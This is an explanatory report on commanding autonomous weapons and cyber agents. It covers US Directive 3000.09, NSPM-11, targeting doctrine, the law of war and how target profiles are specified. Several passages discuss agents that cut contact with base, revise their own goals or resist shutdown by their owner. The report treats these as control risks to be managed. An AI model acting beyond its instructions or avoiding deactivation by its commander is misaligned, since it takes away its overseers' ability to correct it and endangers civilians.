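# Command and control of autonomous weapons and cyber agents: specifying targets, building in safeguards and marking cyber weapons

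## What are autonomous weapons and cyber agents, and what does it mean to command them?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. An autonomous cyber agent is software that pursues an assigned goal in computer networks over time and chooses its own steps without real-time human control. Autonomous weapons have existed since at least the early 1990s, when Israel's Harpy drone appeared. Autonomous cyber agents are newer, and experts still disagree about which programs qualify. Both appeal to militaries because they keep working when a radio link fails and software can act faster than people.

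Command and control is the authority to direct forces, and the orders, communications and procedures commanders use to exercise it. A commander can correct a pilot over the radio, and the pilot can ask the commander to clarify an unclear order. An autonomous system may allow neither, so the commander has to put most of what they want into the instructions before launch.

### Where autonomy begins

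An operator on the ground steers a remotely operated drone, chooses its target and fires, as a pilot on board would. A homing missile can follow a moving ship after launch, but a person chose the ship, so the US military calls the missile semi-autonomous. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) distinguishes semi-autonomous from fully autonomous weapons by who or what selects the target, meaning the individual object or particular group of objects to attack. An operator who designates one formation of tanks has selected a target, but if the operator designates only a model of tank, a machine that then hunts for tanks of that model is selecting its own targets.

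The Harpy shows that a weapon can select its own targets using fairly simple technology. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, describes how it works in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). A crew can launch it into an area without knowing where any target is. It circles, compares any radar signals it detects with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars, and dives on a confirmed match. If the radar stops emitting, it breaks off the attack. The crew doesn't know at launch which radar it will hit, or whether it will hit one.

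Autonomous weapons are harder to distinguish from automatic devices, which give a fixed response to a fixed trigger. A pressure mine explodes under enough weight, without searching for targets or comparing them. But no person selects the mine's victim either, and on a literal reading the US definition might include mines. The Department of Defense avoids the question by excluding mines from its policy. In *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, Haataja (2024) doubts that sorting systems into automatic, automated and autonomous helps much, because autonomy comes in degrees and a system can have it for one function and lack it for another. A workable test is to ask what the machine determines that no human has determined. The Harpy determines which radar to attack, where and when, while a mine determines nothing because the victim's own step sets it off.

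Governments have not agreed on how to define autonomous weapons. A UN group of governmental experts has debated these weapons for years under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and it uses a characterization based on capability. According to an unofficial United Nations transcript of the group's closing session in 2026, its chair explained that only what a system is capable of doing matters, not its purpose or primary function.

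That test gives an odd result for weapons that can do more on their own than their users allow. The Altius drones made by the American company Anduril can recognise and track targets and can reportedly fly a whole mission unaided. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* recounts a 2023 statement by the company's chief executive that an operator still makes the final decision on each attack. The Altius would seem to be autonomous by the chair's test, though it is semi-autonomous as its users reportedly run it. A commander may thus be able to change how autonomous a weapon is with an order or a setting, without changing the hardware.

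### Guarino's six traits

Software needs its own definition, because every program runs by itself in some sense. Alessandro Guarino, of the Italian firm StudioAG, made an early attempt in "Autonomous Intelligent Agents in Cyber Offence", a paper in the proceedings *2013 5th International Conference on Cyber Conflict*, which NATO's cyber defence centre (CCD COE) published in Tallinn in 2013. He took four traits from a 1996 definition by the computer scientists Stan Franklin and Art Graesser, and added two.

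1. An agent belongs to an environment. Outside the one its makers designed it for, it may be useless, or no agent at all.
2. It senses that environment and acts on it. For software, sensing means reading what is on a network, and acting means changing it.
3. It has a goal. In warfare, someone assigns it a target.
4. Its activity continues over time.
5. It holds an internal model of its surroundings, its goal included, along with some measure of which outcomes it prefers.
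6. It learns. It acquires new knowledge and can revise its model of the world, and possibly its goals and preferences too.

Computer scientists call the measure of preference in the fifth trait a utility function, a rule that scores possible states of the world. An agent with a utility function predicts what each available action would lead to and takes the action with the best expected score. Guarino borrowed the idea from the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who contrast this kind of agent with the simple reflex agent, a program that has no model of its surroundings and only maps an input to a response.

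The list is hard to satisfy. Guarino wrote in 2013 that no true autonomous agent was known, at least from unclassified sources. Even Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian centrifuges, failed his test, chiefly because it could not learn and its makers had fixed its targeting criteria in advance. Haataja counts Stuxnet as autonomous because he defines an autonomous system as one that can operate in an environment in pursuit of its goal without direct or real-time human control, whatever technique it uses. He reasons that the law mostly deals with the effects a system causes, and the damage to a centrifuge is the same whether or not the software can learn.

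Haataja's broader definition is more useful for studying command, because the commander's difficulty begins when nobody can reach the system any longer, and that happens with simple programs as well as learning ones. But Guarino's sixth trait adds a difficulty that simple programs do not pose. If an agent can revise its own goals, even a perfectly precise order at launch does not guarantee a precise target a week later.

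Guarino also sorted software agents by role and by architecture. An agent's role is either to gather intelligence, usually without doing damage or being noticed, or to carry out destructive military operations. Its architecture is either monolithic or decentralised. A monolithic agent is a single piece of software, or a set of parts that cannot operate independently, such as a program and the data files it needs. A decentralised agent consists of many simple, similar components that act together and share what they find. Guarino valued decentralised agents for their resilience, because they have no central point of control for a defender to disable and the defender must find and remove every component separately. This could also make them hard for their owner to shut down.

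### How far the AI agents of 2026 fit

Programs have come considerably closer to meeting Guarino's list since he wrote it. In 2016 the US research agency DARPA held the Cyber Grand Challenge, a closed contest in which programs defended their own software and attacked that of rivals with no human help. Haataja reports that the winner, Mayhem, found and repaired flaws, exploited flaws in its competitors' programs, and decided which rivals to attack and how to divide its computing resources. Ee, Rosen and colleagues report in *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* that AI agents have since carried out significant portions of real state-sponsored cyber campaigns autonomously, and that within months AI models went from almost no success on expert-level security challenges to meaningful success rates.

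Agents that can do this clearly have the first three traits: they work inside a network, read and change it, and pursue a goal that someone gave them. They also have the fourth, at least for the duration of the portions they handle. They have the fifth in a looser form than Guarino imagined. An agent built on a language model can build a description of the network as it works, but its preferences usually lie in written instructions and in tendencies learned during training, where no one can read them as a score.

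Whether such an agent has the sixth trait, learning, depends on how strictly one reads it. The agent can note what failed and try something else, so it learns within a mission. But the underlying model normally stays as its developer trained it, so the agent loses what it learned once the notes are gone. The agent is also said to have carried out only "significant portions" of a campaign, so people may have done the rest. Guarino's 2013 verdict may therefore still hold on a strict reading, but by the definition at the start of this section, autonomous cyber agents exist and states have used them.

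### The command problem

Guarino's paper has one short passage on command and control, which covers most of the questions a military still has to answer before it releases an agent.

Guarino first recommended that commanders state the agent's goal and targets precisely and program them in beforehand. This makes the agent's task easier and keeps the operation as far as possible within the law. But he expected commanders to be tempted to leave the agent some freedom, especially over targets of opportunity, which the agent finds during the mission and the original order did not name. Suppose a commander sends an agent against the computers of an air-defence headquarters, and on the way it finds the control system of a fuel depot. A human raider would radio for permission or use judgement, but the agent will do whatever its instructions imply, and whoever wrote them may never have considered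 fuel depots.

The staff must next decide how much the agent and its base may communicate during the mission, and in which direction. If messages run only from agent to base, the commander receives intelligence and can watch, but cannot intervene. If they run both ways, the base can send new instructions, choose a different target, or order the agent to destroy itself. Guarino did not say in 2013 which arrangement he preferred, but in a later position paper, *Internal Architecture for Software Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, he wrote that for practical and legal reasons nobody would deploy an agent without any means of controlling it. He described a link through which the agent reports home and receives updated intelligence, a new agenda or a self-destruct command.

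But a link to the commander makes an agent harder to conceal. In his 2013 conclusions, Guarino listed as one military attraction of these agents their ability to attack for long periods without supervision or contact with a command structure, which would make their origin harder to discover. A commander who wants to be able to stop an agent therefore has to accept a greater risk that the enemy will notice it, and one who cares most about secrecy will be inclined to cut the link and rely on the agent's briefing.

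An agent's briefing also goes out of date. Guarino described cyberspace as an environment where an agent can see only a tiny fraction of its surroundings, defenders actively work against it, and the network changes during the operation. He added that the commander of a cyber agent is separated from its actions in time as well as space. The pilot of a remote drone is far from the target but sees it when firing, whereas the people who brief an agent may have moved on to other work by the time it acts. Guarino therefore thought that commanding a true agent would consist mainly of specifying its targets and objectives precisely before the mission.

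Haataja similarly describes autonomy as a form of control, exercised before activation instead of continuously. Guarino thought it reasonable to regard an agent that makes its own decisions as a "state agent" in the legal sense, a status that normally belongs to people acting for a government, whereas Haataja regards it as a tool with no separate legal standing. Haataja's view is more convincing. A subordinate can understand an unlawful order, refuse it and face a court for obeying it, and software can do none of these in a way that would relieve the person who sent it of responsibility. But this tool may choose a route, and even a victim, that its user did not foresee, and a theory of command modelled on the rifle does not cover that.

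Guarino concluded that militaries would have to develop a doctrine for such agents, down to detailed tactics, techniques and procedures. He also suggested that a future treaty might require identification marks in the agents' code.

### One order, from the law to the machine

Doctrine is one of four kinds of rule that apply to a military order, and people outside the armed forces often confuse them. To see how they differ, suppose a commander wants the radars guarding an enemy airfield disabled before dawn and has a weapon like the Harpy to do it.

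The law of war, also called international humanitarian law or the law of armed conflict, comes from treaties and the settled practice of states. It binds the commander's country whatever its current government thinks of it, although a treaty binds only the states that have joined it. It allows an attack on an air-defence radar but not on a civilian one.

A policy directive is an instruction from a government or ministry to its own forces. It might determine whether they may field autonomous weapons and how much human judgement the use of those weapons must involve. A government can change its directive on its own. For example, President Trump ordered an updated version of the US directive on autonomous weapons in June 2026, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

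Doctrine is official guidance on how forces plan and act, including how a commander's staff choose targets. In NATO's procedure, as Sari summarises it, political guidance defines which sets of targets the staff may consider. Officers then locate and study candidates, test the intelligence behind them, check that each is a lawful objective, and rank them by priority. Doctrine can also describe practices that forces have not yet adopted. Bloomberg reporters who saw the US targeting doctrine of April 2026 said it describes a future in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, but a Pentagon official told them that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

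Rules of engagement are orders that set when, where and against whom a military may use force in a particular operation. They might forbid any strike within five kilometres of a border, or require a general's approval for one inside a town. They can be stricter than the law, for political reasons or out of caution, but they cannot permit anything illegal.

The weapon itself receives only a search area, a time window, a library of radar signatures and a threshold for how close a match must be. Whatever the four kinds of rule require must either be translated into those settings or stay with a human who can still intervene.

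The same four layers would apply less evenly if the commander had sent a cyber agent against the radars' control computers. The US directive does not cover cyberspace capabilities, and Haataja found in 2024 that states generally have no specific public policy on autonomous ones. Jody Prescott, a US military law specialist writing in the same NATO CCD COE volume as Guarino, argued that the law of armed conflict probably applies when an operation will foreseeably injure people or damage objects, and that only national rules of engagement probably apply when it merely alters or deletes unimportant data. He placed attacks between these two cases if their direct effects stay inside computers but their indirect effects outside are very serious. Command is difficult even without autonomy. In a study that Prescott cites, 21 senior US officers with cyber experience reported unclear lines of authority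 and difficulty in applying both the law and the rules of engagement.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Three principles of the law of war govern the attack itself.

Distinction requires an attacker to tell military objectives and combatants apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at military objectives and combatants. The airfield's air-defence radar is a lawful target, but a weather service's radar on the next hill is not, even if its signal looks similar.

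Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target when the attacker expects incidental harm to civilians that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. If the enemy has put the radar on the roof of an occupied apartment block and the aircraft it protected have already left, the commander must not attack the radar, because destroying it would gain little and might kill many people.

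The rule of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and to spare civilians. If the radar is beside a market and will still be there at night, the commander should wait until the market is empty.

Autonomy makes the duty to verify targets particularly hard to meet. Sari divides that duty into four tasks: gathering information about the target, judging how reliable the information is, deciding the target's legal status, and confirming that the object under attack is that target. Before launching a Harpy, people can decide that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, and can set the library and the threshold. But they cannot confirm an individual radar that the weapon has not yet found, so the weapon does that itself.

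According to Sari, the International Committee of the Red Cross holds that humans must make such legal judgements, and must therefore be satisfied, when they activate a weapon, that every strike it might make will be lawful. Sari objects that this reasoning would ultimately outlaw every autonomous weapon, which the Committee does not propose. His objection is strong when the search area is large and the mission long. It is weaker when a weapon spends an hour searching for warships in an empty stretch of sea, which is roughly the kind of use that the Committee's proposed limits on area, duration and target type would still allow.

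Sari sees three ways to meet the obligations that arise only after launch. The weapon can hand the decision back to an operator, which loses the speed that made autonomy attractive. It can make the assessment itself, which for proportionality is widely thought to be beyond current systems. Or its designers can build it to break off any attack that would require a judgement it cannot make. This last option is the least technically demanding, but the weapon would have to abandon many attacks that a human commander could lawfully have ordered.

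## What do military rules require today?

The US military already has a rule much like the last of Sari's options. Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, a weapon that cannot complete an attack within the limits its commander intended must break off the attack or request more input from an operator. The Department of Defense has published two main editions of the directive, both titled *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and 2023. The 2023 edition is the latest available, although President Trump ordered a new one in June 2026.

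Neither edition bans autonomous weapons, but some Pentagon leaders saw the first as a bureaucratic barrier to building them, according to Lawfare. The department rewrote it mainly to make it clearer. One official called the second edition "a clarification, not a major change" on the website of the Pentagon's manufacturing technology programme, DoD ManTech. That is mostly right, though a few of the small changes matter.

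### Human judgment, time and area

Both editions of the directive require designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither glossary defines the phrase, but it cannot mean that a person must approve every shot, because the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can fire without such approval.

The best clue to the standard's meaning is a check that senior officials must make before a weapon enters development. In the 2023 edition, they must check whether the design allows for human judgment in the "planning and employment processes" that the department foresees for the weapon. A commander may therefore exercise that judgment while planning, by choosing the weapon, the place and the time. A crew that launched a Harpy into an area where every radar was hostile could probably meet the standard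 without knowing which radar the weapon would hit.

A standard this loose can apply to both a ship's gun that has seconds to stop a missile and a drone that searches for hours, but an outsider can hardly ever show that a commander failed to meet it.

The limits on an attack are more concrete. In 2012 the department required weapons to complete engagements within the timeframe the commander and operator intended. In 2023 it added limits on geographic area and other relevant environmental and operational constraints. Suppose a commander sends a weapon to search one valley for an hour, and after forty minutes the wind carries it over the next valley. The weapon is still within the 2012 time limit, but the 2023 text requires it to stop or ask the operator.

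However, the directive sets no numerical limits on area or duration. If a commander intended a weapon to search a whole province for two days, this rule would not prevent it. The rule is meant to keep the weapon within its commander's intentions, and it leaves limits on those intentions to the law of war and the rules of engagement.

### What the tests must show

The directive requires two kinds of checking. Verification and validation establish whether the hardware and software meet their specification and suit their purpose. Test and evaluation means trying the weapon out, first during development and then in realistic operations against an adaptive adversary. Testers must also look for emergent behaviour, which nobody designed and which appears only when the system's parts interact with each other or with a complicated environment.

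In 2012 the department wrote that these measures would "ensure" that weapons function as anticipated, but in 2023 it asked only for "sufficient confidence". The newer wording is more realistic, since no set of tests can cover everything an enemy might do, but someone must still decide how much confidence is sufficient. The 2023 glossary also accepts some risk of failure. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still achieving the mission, which does not require reaching the lowest possible risk by never firing.

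Software changes after a weapon has passed its tests, so both editions require more testing after each change. Testers check that critical safety features still work and look for new operating states, such as a mode in which the weapon searches, tracks or fires. They should catch, for example, an update that lets a weapon go from searching to firing without first tracking its target. In 2012 the department ordered tests of every new or revised state. In 2023 it made these tests subject to the direction of one official, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

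For weapons that use AI, the 2023 edition adds that engineers must be able to reprogram them quickly if they don't behave as intended. It also applies the department's five ethical principles for AI. One of these, "governable", requires that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour.

### Senior review and how a weapon avoids it

The directive's strictest check is a review by three of the Pentagon's most senior officials, once before formal development and again before the military fields the weapon. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The third approval must come from the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and from the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

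At the first review, the officials check whether the design and plans allow for human judgment, respect the limits of time and area, account for risks to people and things that are not targets, and come with a preliminary legal review. At the second, they require adequate training for operators, completed tests, a completed full legal review, and ongoing monitoring for changes in the environment, the data or the way troops use the weapon.

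An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that it falls outside the original approval. It will be hard to judge when a weapon has changed that much if its developers regularly retrain its software.

Most of the differences between the two editions concern which weapons can skip the senior review.

| Use of the weapon | 2012 edition | 2023 edition |
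|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous attack on targets an operator selected | Exempt. On an uncrewed craft, the weapon must not start selecting targets if it loses contact | Exempt, if the weapon has no mode in which it is meant to be autonomous |
| Supervised local defence of a crewed base, ship or vehicle against sudden or massed attack | Exempt, unless the weapon selects people as targets | Exempt against equipment only. The weapon may be networked and stand away from what it defends |
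| Supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Senior review | Exempt against equipment only |
| Non-lethal attack without physical force on equipment, such as some jamming | Exempt | Exempt |
| Any other autonomous attack | Senior review | Senior review |

"Supervised" here means that an operator can end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. The weapon may still fire without the operator's approval.

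The largest practical change is the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The 2012 exemption was based on the presence of a crew, whose lives might depend on a gun that reacts faster than they can. Since 2023, the same speed has also justified an exemption when only a machine is at risk.

The 2023 text omits the earlier rule about lost contact. This may change little in practice, because a drone designed to choose its own targets once its link failed would have an autonomous mode and would need senior review. But designers now have to work this out from a definition instead of following an explicit rule. Both editions allow weapons that select people, provided the senior officials approve them.

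The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent. The 2012 waiver clause explicitly barred waiving the legal review. The 2023 clause does not, but a separate paragraph, which the waiver does not cover, still requires the armed services to ensure that lawyers review every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

### How much the review has done

In 2019, seven years after the directive took effect, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense, a trade news outlet, that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review, the directive's strictest check. The outlet's reporters suggested that either nobody had proposed a weapon both autonomous and lethal enough to trigger the review, or officials had waived it for any that qualified.

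The Pentagon relies more on the ordinary reviews, and it is trying to speed some of them up. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memorandum on counter-drone systems that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026. Under the memorandum, lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk, and an approver who rejects a request must sign an explanation. The memorandum does not change the rules on operational use.

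A drone is equipment, so an operator-supervised gun that shoots down drones around a base would normally be exempt from the senior review. The main remaining requirements are the legal and safety reviews. Ten days may well be enough to review a simple jammer, but it is less clear whether that is enough for a weapon that has to tell an attacking drone from a medical one.

Evidence from inside such projects is rare. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of ten officials involved in ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's tenets for responsible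 AI, set out in a 2021 memorandum. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

These answers do not prove that anyone broke Directive 3000.09, because the tenets are guidance, some of the ten projects were at an early stage, and some were surveillance or decision tools rather than weapons. But the directive makes monitoring a condition of fielding an autonomous weapon that needs senior review, and officials who do not know whether a weapon will be monitored cannot easily assure reviewers that it will be. The Pentagon office that helps teach staff about the tenets had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

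### The gap for cyber agents

The 2012 edition excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems for cyberspace operations, and the 2023 edition excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous "cyberspace capabilities". Neither gives a reason for the exclusion.

The rules produce odd results for the commander who wants an airfield's radars disabled before dawn. A missile that chooses which radar to strike needs two rounds of senior approval. A jammer that chooses which radar to blind also falls under the directive but is exempt from senior review. A software agent that shuts the radar down through its control computer falls outside the directive, even if it could spread from there into the civilian air-traffic system.

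The directive does not require anyone to limit how long or where that agent operates, test it against an adaptive defender, train its operators, provide a way to deactivate it or get a senior official's signature. The rules of engagement still bind the commander, as does the law of war where it applies. The Pentagon may also have classified rules for such agents. If so, the public cannot tell whether they are stricter or looser than those for missiles.

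### NSPM-11 and the overdue directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* of 5 June 2026 partly fills this gap. It requires all AI adopted by the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and it does not exclude cyberspace. A military cyber agent built on an AI model would therefore have to meet this standard, though the memorandum sets up no review like the one for autonomous weapons.

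The White House defines controllability as being able to watch how a system runs and what results from it, and to "take corrective action as needed". If an agent far from its base can only send messages home, its commander can watch it but not correct it. If the agent keeps silent to avoid discovery, the commander can do neither, and on a strict reading the agent is not controllable until it makes contact again. On a lenient reading, "as needed" sets no deadline, so correcting the software after the mission could count. The definition does not settle which reading is right, and this is the question that commanders of cyber agents most need answered.

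Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. A weapon could be steerable without being controllable if its makers had shaped its behaviour well but nobody could reach it after launch.

The memorandum also requires agencies to make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. An AI developer may therefore build in ways for a commander to stop a system, but may not keep the ability to disable it.

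The memorandum gave the Secretary of War, as the administration now calls the defense secretary, 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, and required a review of the directive every year afterwards. It also asked for its own classified annex within 90 days and for standard methods of testing national security AI within 120 days. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), points out that the directive has never before had a fixed revision cycle. Frequent review suits a technology that changes this fast, but it also gives every administration a regular chance to loosen the rules and makes it harder for officers to know which version they trained on.

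The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September 2026. Searches up to early December found no new edition and no report of one. The Pentagon may have met the deadline with an unpublished update, but in that case outsiders cannot tell what changed.

The department has been quicker to reorganise. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the military's scattered drone efforts. A memorandum of 30 November set deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating its commander and 1 October 2027 for starting operations (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command's approved mission is to rapidly build and sustain large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems. A new command of this rank needs authority from Congress, though the planners noted that the secretary could delegate his existing powers if Congress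 passes no law.

### The unpublished targeting doctrine

Two months before the President's order, the Joint Staff revised its doctrine on joint targeting, the procedure by which US forces decide what to fire at. The revision is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not released it, and the only public edition dates from 2018. Outsiders know about the revision from Bloomberg reporters who reviewed it and whose account NDTV carried.

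The forecast that AI will act while humans monitor it comes from a new chapter on the future of targeting. The chapter adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

The revision also adds material on limiting harm to civilians. It appeared weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab that killed an estimated 120 children. Bloomberg could not establish whether the revision drew on the war in Iran. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the updates came from a process lasting several years.

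A Pentagon official replied to Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This does not contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing present practice and the chapter is about the future. But the official's assurance goes further than the written rules. Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop, and it exempts from senior review some defensive weapons that fire under supervision alone. The official also did not say which decisions count as critical, so it is unclear how much the assurance covers. On the day Bloomberg published its account, the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents for battle management and targeting, with human judgment "at the center of every targeting decision".

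### Britain, NATO and China

Other militaries have published less detailed rules. In a 2022 policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the British Ministry of Defence called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The phrase is about as open to interpretation as the American one. In 2024 the ministry added JSP 936, an internal directive on dependable AI that covers military AI in general.

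NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. One of them, governability, closely resembles the Pentagon's principle. Under it, users should be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. However, NATO owns few weapons itself, and its members decide which to approve.

China's position is best known from a paper it submitted to the UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2022. The paper calls a weapon unacceptable if it is lethal, operates without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that go beyond what people expected. The wording suggests that a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, so adding an off switch would be enough to make it acceptable. The Harpy would also be acceptable, because it does not learn.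 The paper states a diplomatic position, which may differ from the orders Chinese commanders receive.

None of these texts contains a provision as specific as the American double review, and all rely on a general phrase about human control or involvement. Governments may have revised any of them since.

### The dispute over the definitions

The order for a new directive started a debate in Washington about what it should cover. CSIS argues that the Pentagon should treat a software-run kill chain (the steps from finding a target to striking it) as a weapon system in its own right. That would require changes to the definition of an autonomous weapon and to regulation, doctrine, tactics and training.

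The text of the directive supports the diagnosis. A program might combine satellite images and radio intercepts, pick out a truck and assign it to a missile battery, whose crew fires within seconds because of an on-screen instruction. The 2023 edition explicitly excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so it doesn't cover the program, which has no warhead. The missile counts as semi-autonomous as long as an operator selected its target, and on paper a human did, even though the software made nearly all of the choice.

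If a broader definition counted every targeting program as a weapon, each substantial change to a program's algorithms could send it back to three of the busiest officials in the Pentagon, who would probably respond with more exemptions or waivers. It would be sensible to distinguish software that gives an operator several options and time to examine them from software whose output the operator has no realistic chance to question. That distinction is hard to write into a definition because it depends as much on how fast a unit works as on what the program does.

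In Just Security, Noah Tan argues that the Pentagon should update its definitions without overhauling them. The Altius drones show where a small change could help. The 2023 exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on whether the department intends a weapon to be autonomous in any of its modes. A drone able to complete a mission alone can therefore avoid senior review as long as nobody intends to use it that way. Basing the exemption on capability instead would close that gap, but it would also require review of many weapons that their users never intend to operate autonomously.

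Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty against autonomous weapons, reviewed the 2023 edition and raised a more basic objection, that it is an inadequate response to the dangers. Changing the definitions would not meet this objection, because a weapon that clearly falls within them can still go into service if three officials approve it, or without their approval if the deputy secretary grants a waiver.

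According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate Armed Services Committee's June 2026 draft of the annual defence bill would keep the vague phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but add requirements. Human operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene or end its action, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The system would have to record the data and logic behind each target selection. The bill would also create a repository for failures and near misses, and forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

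The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology, but it would also write the senior review into law. Only Congress could then repeal the requirement, whereas a defense secretary can rewrite a directive every year, as the President has now invited him to do.

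## How can a target be specified for an autonomous weapon in the physical world?

Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to stay within its commander's intentions, so someone must first write those intentions in a form the weapon can follow. A weapon can search only for readings its sensors pick up, such as heat, shape, speed, sound or radio signals, and not for a category like "the enemy's air defences". A target profile is the set of readings that a weapon treats as a target. *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives examples that include the shape, the infrared or radar signature, and the speed and direction of a type of military vehicle.

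### From the commander's intent to the profile

Suppose again that a commander wants aircraft to reach an enemy airfield safely before dawn, and has a radar-seeking munition like the Harpy. The staff identify air-defence radars as the threat and confirm that they are lawful targets. Engineers then fill the munition's library with features it can detect, such as the frequency of each radar's signal and the timing of its pulses. Someone also sets the threshold for a match.

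The commander wanted to keep aircraft safe, but the order has become an instruction to attack signals that match a profile. The munition cannot find a hostile radar that stays switched off, though that radar is still dangerous and a lawful target. A radar of the same model across the border in a neutral country matches the profile, but the munition must not attack it. The signal also does not show whether the enemy has parked the radar beside a hospital.

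The target profile of a drone that recognises tanks from camera images is harder to inspect. Its developers train a neural network on thousands of pictures labelled "tank" or "not a tank", adjusting it until its answers mostly match the labels. In flight, the network gives each object a score, and the drone treats anything above a threshold as a tank. Officers can check that a radar library lists the right radars, but they cannot tell from the network's millions of numbers which features it uses to identify a tank. It might rely on the gun and the tracks, or on the mud that happened to surround most tanks in the training pictures.

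The ICRC argues that using a weapon whose output its user cannot understand, predict or explain amounts to firing blind. On this view, such a weapon would be indiscriminate by nature and therefore illegal. This is a demanding test for a neural network. If thorough trials have shown how often a target-recognition network errs in conditions like those of the mission, a commander can predict its performance fairly well without being able to explain it. But conditions change, and without an explanation nobody can say beforehand which changes will affect its performance. The ICRC's argument is strongest against a weapon that goes on learning after launch, because the trials would have tested an earlier version of its software.

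Even if a weapon recognised objects perfectly, its target profile would not fully match the legal definition of a target. Under the law of war, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Sensors can detect an object's nature fairly well, because objects such as tanks have recognisable shapes. They are much worse at detecting use. A school keeps the same shape when troops set up a headquarters in it and it becomes a military objective.

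The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians before the weapon strikes. The ICRC therefore wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. This would make autonomous weapons less useful against the many armed groups that fight from pickup trucks, which only other weapons could then attack.

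The restriction would not prevent every error either. A tank may be a wreck, or the commander's own side may have captured it and be driving it. A weapon that cannot tell friend from foe is dangerous to its own side. In 2003, for example, American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in the Iraq war.

### What a usable specification contains

Lawyers disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins. The ICRC holds that every engagement is a separate attack, and that each begins when a person activates the weapon. It compares this with the treaty rules on mines, several of which apply as soon as soldiers lay the mines. This view fits its demand that commanders be satisfied, when they activate a weapon, that every possible strike will be lawful. Nobody can be sure of that for a weapon that may roam for days, so a usable specification has to reduce the number of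 possible strikes.

The table shows what such a specification might contain for each weapon. The figures are illustrative.

| Part | Radar-seeking munition | Image-recognition drone |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Two models of hostile air-defence radar | One model of enemy tank |
| Area | A circle of 10 km around the airfield | One valley, excluding the village and its road |
| Duration | 40 minutes before dawn | 30 minutes after entering the valley |
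| Number of engagements | One, because the munition destroys itself | At most four |
| Expected civilian presence | None at the known radar sites. A weather radar stands outside the circle | None, according to footage from the previous evening |
| Conditions that cancel the attack | The radar stops emitting, or the munition loses track of its own position | The drone sees people on foot near the tank, counts far more vehicles than expected, or loses a clear view |

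Each part makes up for a weakness in another. The profile cannot distinguish a hostile radar from a neutral one of the same model, so the staff draw the area to exclude the neutral one. The estimate of civilian presence becomes less reliable by the hour, so the duration should depend on how fast people could return to the valley. A limit on engagements reduces the damage if the staff have misjudged everything else, though it does not make any single strike more accurate.

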